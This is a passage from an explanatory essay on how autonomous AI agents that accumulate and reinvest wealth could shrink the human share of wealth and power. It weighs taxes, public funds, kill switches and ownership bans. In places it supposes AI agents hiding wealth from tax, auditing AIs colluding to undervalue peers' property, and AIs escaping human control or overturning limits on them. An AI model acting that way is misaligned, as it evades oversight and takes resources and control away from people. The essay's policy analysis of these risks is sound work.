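These studies are better at explaining how democracies began than what keeps them going. Manufacturing now employs less than a tenth of American workers, for example, yet the country still holds elections. However, most people who left factories found other work that employers needed, which would not happen under full automation.

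### Can people have power without useful work?

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country supports large numbers of people whose work has little market value, including old, disabled and destitute people. This arrangement can sustain itself. If one rich person evades taxes, courts funded by the other rich people's taxes make him pay, and the others pay because the courts would do the same to them.

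Assadi accepts that old people are a weak test. Disabled and destitute people are a better one. In the United States in 2026, a disabled person with little work history and almost no savings can get at most $994 a month from the main federal programme, while the average retired worker gets about $2,070. Part of the gap is due to retired workers having paid into the system, but it still suggests that a society can go on supporting people who don't work without supporting them generously.

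Another reply, from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is that "real power" can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. People might keep the power to destroy even when they are no longer needed for production, since AI could make it easier for almost anyone to do great damage, for example by designing a virus. The essay also draws a comparison with physical work, which used to keep people fit. Now they have to go to the gym, and they might likewise have to design a source of political power to replace the one their work gave them.

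Nobody would want to rely on viruses, and the authors hope for a power that gives people a say without endangering the world. A virus would also be a poor weapon against AI agents, because it would kill people and leave the machines unharmed. People could influence AI owners only if they could damage data centres or power supplies, which the owners would guard.

Private weapons have not been a reliable source of political power either. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and finds little connection between democracy and an armed population. Libya had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 needed NATO air support. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy and puts more weight on governments' need for soldiers, since most European countries introduced universal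 suffrage around the time of major wars. Automated armies would remove that need too.

Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But Garfinkel sees much the same facts as reasons for the rich to oppose democracy. Patel's advice to bargain early therefore also applies to votes.

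### Does wealth already buy policy?

If the rich already decide policy in democracies, people's votes might not protect them once AI agents are far richer than they are. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known American study of whether the rich decide policy. It covers 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. For each proposal, Gilens and Page used opinion surveys to estimate support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 per cent of the population. They checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

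The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposed changes when only a fifth of affluent people supported them, and 45 per cent when four fifths did. Once Gilens and Page took account of the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

The two income groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate one group's influence from the other's. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, notes that the correlation between their preferences is 0.78, where 1 would mean they move together perfectly. Bashir (2015) uses a simulation to argue that, when preferences are this closely correlated, the statistical test can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page dispute the simulation in a published reply.

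Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted outcomes in the same data. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the richer group got its way 53 per cent of the time. In Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, Branham calls this basically a coin flip. But the surveys can't show how much influence billionaires have, because the "rich" in this study include many doctors and lawyers.

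Middle-income people benefit from agreeing with affluent people, even if they have no influence of their own. Enns argues in *Reconsidering the Middle* that they often get the policies they favour because affluent people favour them too. He and Gilens both accept that this "democracy by coincidence" may be troubling. If the affluent decided everything, middle-income people would still get their way on about nine proposals in ten. AIs that own wealth might have much less in common with people, since they wouldn't breathe the air, send children to school or need hospitals. If these AIs decided everything and agreed with people on only half of proposals, people would get their way half the time.

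### Countries that live on oil

In some countries, the government already gets most of its money from oil or gas instead of from its citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less to people they don't need to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide their citizens with free health care and many government jobs. But citizens of both countries lack the power to choose their rulers.

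Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries for much longer, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had owned. If they are right, the danger comes from the government collecting the money itself, as it would if it taxed AI companies and handed out the proceeds.

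Oil fields also can't be moved, unlike AI capital, which might make the comparison too pessimistic. Von Knebel notes that elites resist democracy more when they can't move their wealth out of reach of taxes. The owner of a data centre can build the next one in another country.

Rulers who don't need their citizens' work may still fear them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits, but didn't offer elections for a national parliament. Based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, we would expect payments like these when a threat appears, and we would expect them to shrink if automated police removed the threat.

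The Gulf states also show that useful work doesn't guarantee political power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they can't vote and usually have no path to citizenship. They have little leverage because employers can replace them and governments can deport them. Citizens get generous benefits even though the economy could manage without most of their labour. Citizenship protects people there better than useful work does, at least while the oil money lasts and the rulers see citizens as their own people.

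Norway gives more reason for hope. It discovered a major oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after adopting universal suffrage, and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norwegians still pay most of the taxes that fund their government, and the oil fund covers only about a quarter of the budget. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but not that it can survive when its citizens' work is worth nothing.

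## What could stop the share from shrinking?

Most measures that could hold the human share steady would get people to spend less, get AI agents to reinvest less, or move wealth from the agents to people. The share equation shows how far each approach can go. Let a be the fraction of their wealth that the agents spend each year, which was zero in the main example. Then

dh/dt = (1 − h)(τ − (c − a)h),

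where c is the fraction of their wealth that people spend and τ is the fraction of AI-held wealth that passes to people each year. If τ is smaller than c − a, the human share, h, settles at τ/(c − a), which is zero when nothing passes to people.

The table applies this to the main example, where the return is 10 per cent and people spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year.

| Measure | Years until agents own half | Human share in the long run |
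|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0% |
| People spend 1% of their wealth a year instead of 4% | 460 | 0% |
| Agents must spend 2% of their wealth a year | 230 | 0% |
| 2% yearly tax on AI-held wealth, and people spend the proceeds | 230 | 0% |
| 2% yearly tax on AI-held wealth, and people save the proceeds | Never | 50% |

### Getting people to spend less

Families can already use trusts to limit what heirs withdraw, and the law once allowed stricter limits. Under a fee tail, an old form of English ownership, land passed down the family line and in principle no heir could sell it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that most Western countries abolished fee tails one or two centuries ago. A trust can last 500 years only if about twenty generations of lawmakers leave it alone, even though the founder will be dead and heirs who want the money can vote.

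A public fund can do the same for a whole population. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has reserved part of the state's oil income for a permanent fund, and the state may use the principal only for investment. Residents have received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. When oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, cutting it to $1,022 a person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A later law limits total withdrawals to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. These rules have protected the fund's capital much better than the dividend, which helps maintain the human share but leaves people who rely on the dividend exposed to cuts.

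Norway's fund pays for public services instead of paying dividends, as Trammell and Ho point out. The government set its spending guideline at 4 per cent of the fund in 2001 and cut it to 3 per cent in 2017 because it expected lower returns. Spending exceeded 3 per cent during the pandemic in 2020, which the guideline allows in bad years. The fund has still grown to own about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares.

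If returns were very high, the share of wealth held by Norway's fund would shrink faster, because the government spends the returns. Alaska bases its withdrawal limit on the fund's past values, so the faster the fund grows, the smaller the percentage of its current value that can be withdrawn. If the fund doubled every year, withdrawals would fall below 1 per cent of its current value.

Governments could also cap private spending, as Trammell and Patel suggest. They say that almost nothing like such a cap exists today, except that Americans can't draw their Social Security while they are young.

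If such a limit cut people's spending in the main example from 4 to 1 per cent of their wealth, they would consume less than they otherwise would have for about 46 years, and more after that. A household with $400,000 could spend only $4,000 a year, so the law would have to exempt small fortunes. The exemption would hardly affect the human share, since small fortunes make up little of human wealth. But voters might repeal the limit long before their grandchildren benefited.

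### Getting agents to reinvest less

Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate, like the one American foundations face, so that the thriftiest owners' wealth can't outgrow everyone else's. If AI agents had to spend the same fraction of their wealth as people do, the human share would stop falling.

Spending would be hard to define in law. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to "spend" on things that are close to investment, such as research. An agent whose only goal was a larger portfolio could obey the law only by wasting money. A tax would slow the portfolio's growth just as much, and people could use the revenue.

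In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how high such a tax should be. They expect governments to rely first on taxing consumption, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. But a consumption tax would miss whatever AI systems use for their own purposes, so governments might eventually have to tax AI-held capital directly.

They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take this year can't grow and provide more later. In their model, an AI owns all the capital and spends a fixed fraction of its resources on its own goals. The government taxes what is left, and people consume the revenue. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the best tax rate equals people's rate of impatience, put at about 4 per cent of the capital a year, whatever the rate of return. If each doubling adds less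 satisfaction than the one before, high returns justify a higher tax, because future people will be rich anyway. In one example, where capital could grow by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

People own nothing in this model, so the human share is always zero. But if the AI spent nothing on its own goals, people would consume exactly as much as if they owned everything and spent 4 per cent of it a year. A tax can therefore fully replace income from ownership for as long as someone can make the AI pay it.

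The drawback of such a tax is slower growth. With a return of 10 per cent, a 4 per cent tax lowers the growth of AI-held wealth to 6 per cent, so after 50 years that wealth is about a seventh of what it would have been. Trammell and Patel expect taxes on capital to do more damage under full automation than today, because lower saving would then permanently reduce the economy's growth rate.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid this problem, since owners can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. But they can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of income today. Suppose AI agents earned a tenth of their wealth each year and 5 per cent of those earnings came from resources. A tax that took all the resource income would raise 0.5 per cent of the agents' wealth a year. If people spent 4 per cent of their own wealth each year, that revenue could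 sustain a human share of at most 12.5 per cent.

Trammell and Patel favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people care less about their heirs' money than their own and so would not save much less in response. The tax would not slow the growth of AI agents' wealth, since agents don't die and leave no inheritance to tax. If the people who received the revenue spent more of it than the heirs would have, the human share would fall faster.

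### Transfers that people spend and transfers they keep

Suppose a government taxes AI-held wealth at 2 per cent a year and gives the money to people, who spend all of it. Human wealth grows at 6 per cent a year, the same as without the payments. The human share falls more slowly only because the tax reduces the growth of AI-held wealth from 10 per cent a year to 8, which would happen even if the government destroyed the money.

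However, the payments let people live far better than their property alone would allow. When people own 1 per cent of all wealth, for every $100 they own, they spend $4 a year from that wealth and receive another $198 a year from the tax. They would lose nearly all of their income if the payments stopped.

If people save the payments instead, the human share settles at τ/c, or 50 per cent. At a return of 10 per cent, the tax takes a fifth of what the agents earn.

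A government could make the payments harder to spend by collecting the tax in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part-ownership of companies that make generative AI. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies receiving large public grants, computing power or contracts give 1 to 5 per cent of their equity to a public fund.

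The transfer has to happen every year, because a single payment would not help for long. If people and AI agents owned equal amounts and the agents handed over 5 per cent of their wealth once, this would undo only about two and a half years of decline.

Transfers between people can even speed the decline. In the earlier example of big spenders and thrifty savers, agents took about 390 years to catch up because the savers came to own most human wealth. If a government kept the two groups equally rich, people would go on spending 4 per cent on average and agents would catch up after 115 years. A policy meant to make people more equal and preserve the human share may therefore also have to limit their spending.

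Governments could also raise people's returns, which would help the human share as much as an equal cut in spending. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings more freely, or making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Riskier banks would need stronger deposit insurance, so taxpayers might pay for bad investments.

### From basic income to a kill switch

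Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy ranks lowest because it gives people no control, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. A universal basic income gives everyone cash, but people control the capital behind it only through the governments they elect.

A sovereign wealth fund goes further, because the government owns shares and can vote them. It also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where the government may be unable to tax it. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, so they can vote and collect dividends without depending on the state. In the most extreme version, each citizen also owns equipment with a device that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it.

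*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the 2026 survey of such proposals, judges them by their effect on inequality among people.

| Policy | How people control the capital | What the survey concludes for full automation | Does it add to the human share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | By voting for the government | If a capital tax pays for it, incomes become more equal but ownership doesn't | Only if people save it |
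| Sovereign fund | The government votes the shares | Mentions it only as a way to fund a basic income | Yes, if the money comes from AI-held wealth |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens vote their own shares | Makes both incomes and ownership more equal | Yes, if the money comes from AI-held wealth |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Citizens can also stop the machines | Does not discuss it | Same as basic capital |

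The survey finds that universal basic capital is the only policy it covers that directly makes ownership more equal. It says that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise some would sell and ownership would become concentrated again. A ban on sales would also stop people from selling their shares to AI agents and spending the money. But the human share of wealth would still shrink if owners spent large dividends, so basic capital needs a payout rule as much as Alaska's fund does.

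According to the survey, taxes on land, energy and consumption would probably reduce inequality less reliably than taxes on capital. It ranks taxes on the output of AI models last, on the grounds that machines, not software, will probably become the scarce input that earns nearly all income. It also considers capping the production of computers and robots, auctioning permits to build them, and giving the revenue to citizens. This would work much like a capital tax that funds a basic income, but would be harder to evade because companies would pay before building anything.

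These rankings don't apply directly to the human share. Basic capital funded only from rich people's holdings leaves h unchanged. The survey suggests that inequality among people might decline again as an economy run by autonomous AI outgrows the human one.

Wossnig also finds that taxing wealth reduces wealth inequality more than taxing income does. In his simulation, wealth taxes lower the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. An income tax that funds a basic income hardly changes the coefficient.

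Trammell and Ho offer three reasons not to just give people cash and let them buy shares. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Wide ownership could protect everyone from a few powerful owners, so each person's shares also benefit other people. And a large fund may invest and use its votes more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they acknowledge "immense risks" if someone implemented them badly. Switching off machines would work like a strike, giving people leverage after their labour had lost its value. But a thief or a hacker could also use the switches, and the switches would become less useful as the human share fell. If people owned 1 per cent of all machines, switching off that 1 per cent would hardly affect the agents unless they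 depended on those machines.

### Where could the capital go?

A tax on AI-held wealth gives the agents a reason to move it abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has the same amount of capital in two countries when one of them raises its tax. She can put all new investment in the low-tax country, without shipping any machines there. With an annual return of 5 per cent, that country has twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade. With a return of 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year.

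With full automation, a factory also no longer has to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel expect that companies could build in almost empty places, and perhaps in international waters or in space, where no country can tax them.

Wossnig's simulation uses estimates of how today's rich people respond to wealth taxes. By these estimates, a tax of 2 per cent would eventually drive about 4 per cent of the wealth abroad and reduce the amount that owners declare by about 1.5 per cent. AI agents would probably move more readily, since they have no homes or children's schools to leave.

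Even a small tax haven could defeat the tax in the long run. Suppose a haven holds 1 per cent of AI-held wealth untaxed and the rest is taxed at 2 per cent a year. Even if no more capital moves there, the haven will hold half of AI-held wealth after 230 years, because its wealth grows faster. If returns were 100 per cent a year and the tax took a fifth of them, this would take 23 years. Wealth that agents hid at home would have the same effect. As the untaxed part grew, τ and the human share would both fall towards zero.

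Countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others and be able to threaten them. Trammell and Patel see some hope that AI will make it easier to monitor and enforce a global agreement.

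Governments could instead tax sales where the customers live. Wossnig finds that this reaches the profits of foreign AI owners, which a tax on residents' wealth misses. The tax would work less well if AI agents mostly traded with one another, because people's purchases would then be a tiny part of the economy.

Someone would also have to collect the tax. Syed and colleagues propose giving every powerful AI agent a digital record of its activity and its registered owner, and sending the tax bill to that owner. This could work for an AI that belongs to a company, but not for one that has hidden its money and has no registered owner. Under full automation, the auditors and police would probably be AI systems too. If the auditors were copies of the agents they audited, or owned similar property, they might undervalue the agents' property. People would need auditors with different interests, such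 as systems that own nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments that no longer need human labour may stop answering to people. If that happened, people would lose the power to tax AI-held wealth just when they needed the money.

### Should AI agents be allowed to own anything?

If AI agents never own or ultimately control any wealth, the human share stays at 100 per cent, however much people spend. Millidge recommends something close to this. He wants people to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, but he would still allow AI systems that carry out limited tasks under human instruction. He thinks companies have little reason to build independent agents, because obedient ones are more useful.

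American law already bars AI systems from owning property, but an effective ban would also have to cover wealth that they control without owning. Imperfect enforcement could be enough. In the main example, human wealth grows at 6 per cent a year. If the authorities found and seized 5 per cent of hidden AI-held wealth each year, that wealth would grow at only 5 per cent, and the human share would rise.

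The bar might slow growth if independent agents were more productive than supervised ones. Countries that allowed independent agents would then have an advantage, and capital would have another reason to move there. Millidge himself thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, and he hopes mainly to gain time until people can merge with AI.

Barring AIs from owning property would also remove the stake in property law that Assadi expects to keep them from robbing people. This would do little harm if developers can build AIs that don't pursue goals of their own, because those AIs don't need such a stake. Otherwise, some AIs will want resources despite the bar and will have good reason to overturn it. People who doubt that developers can build AIs without goals of their own might prefer to let agents own property and tax it. If people saved the proceeds of a 2 per cent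 tax, the agents would keep four fifths of their returns and people would keep half of all wealth.

### What has to come first?

The human share of wealth approaches the same level whether the tax starts on the first day or much later. Suppose people wait until they own only a tenth of all wealth, then introduce the 2 per cent tax and save the proceeds. Their share rises to 40 per cent after about 50 years and continues towards 50 per cent. But a group with a tenth of all wealth would have to make the owners of the other nine tenths pay the tax.

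Existing institutions could help with the tax. Korinek and Lockwood point out that corporate taxes already apply to legal entities that aren't human. But companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, so much of the ordinary return on capital escapes the tax. Governments would have to change these deductions before they could use the corporate tax to harvest AI-held wealth.

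Korinek and Lockwood would start by broadening ownership of capital before AI displaces most labour. They list sovereign funds that invest in AI, universal basic capital and windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits. Shares also work as insurance, because they pay little if AI disappoints and a great deal if it transforms the economy, which is when taxes on wages would raise the least. Windfall clauses are the weakest of the three measures, because a company could try to renegotiate its promise once its profits were large enough to matter.

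Measures that opponents could later block most need an early start. Before companies without human owners had money for lobbying, people would have to decide whether to allow them. People would also have to secure human control over tax records and enforcement while officials were still human. And countries would have to agree on how to tax mobile capital before any tax haven grew strong enough to refuse.
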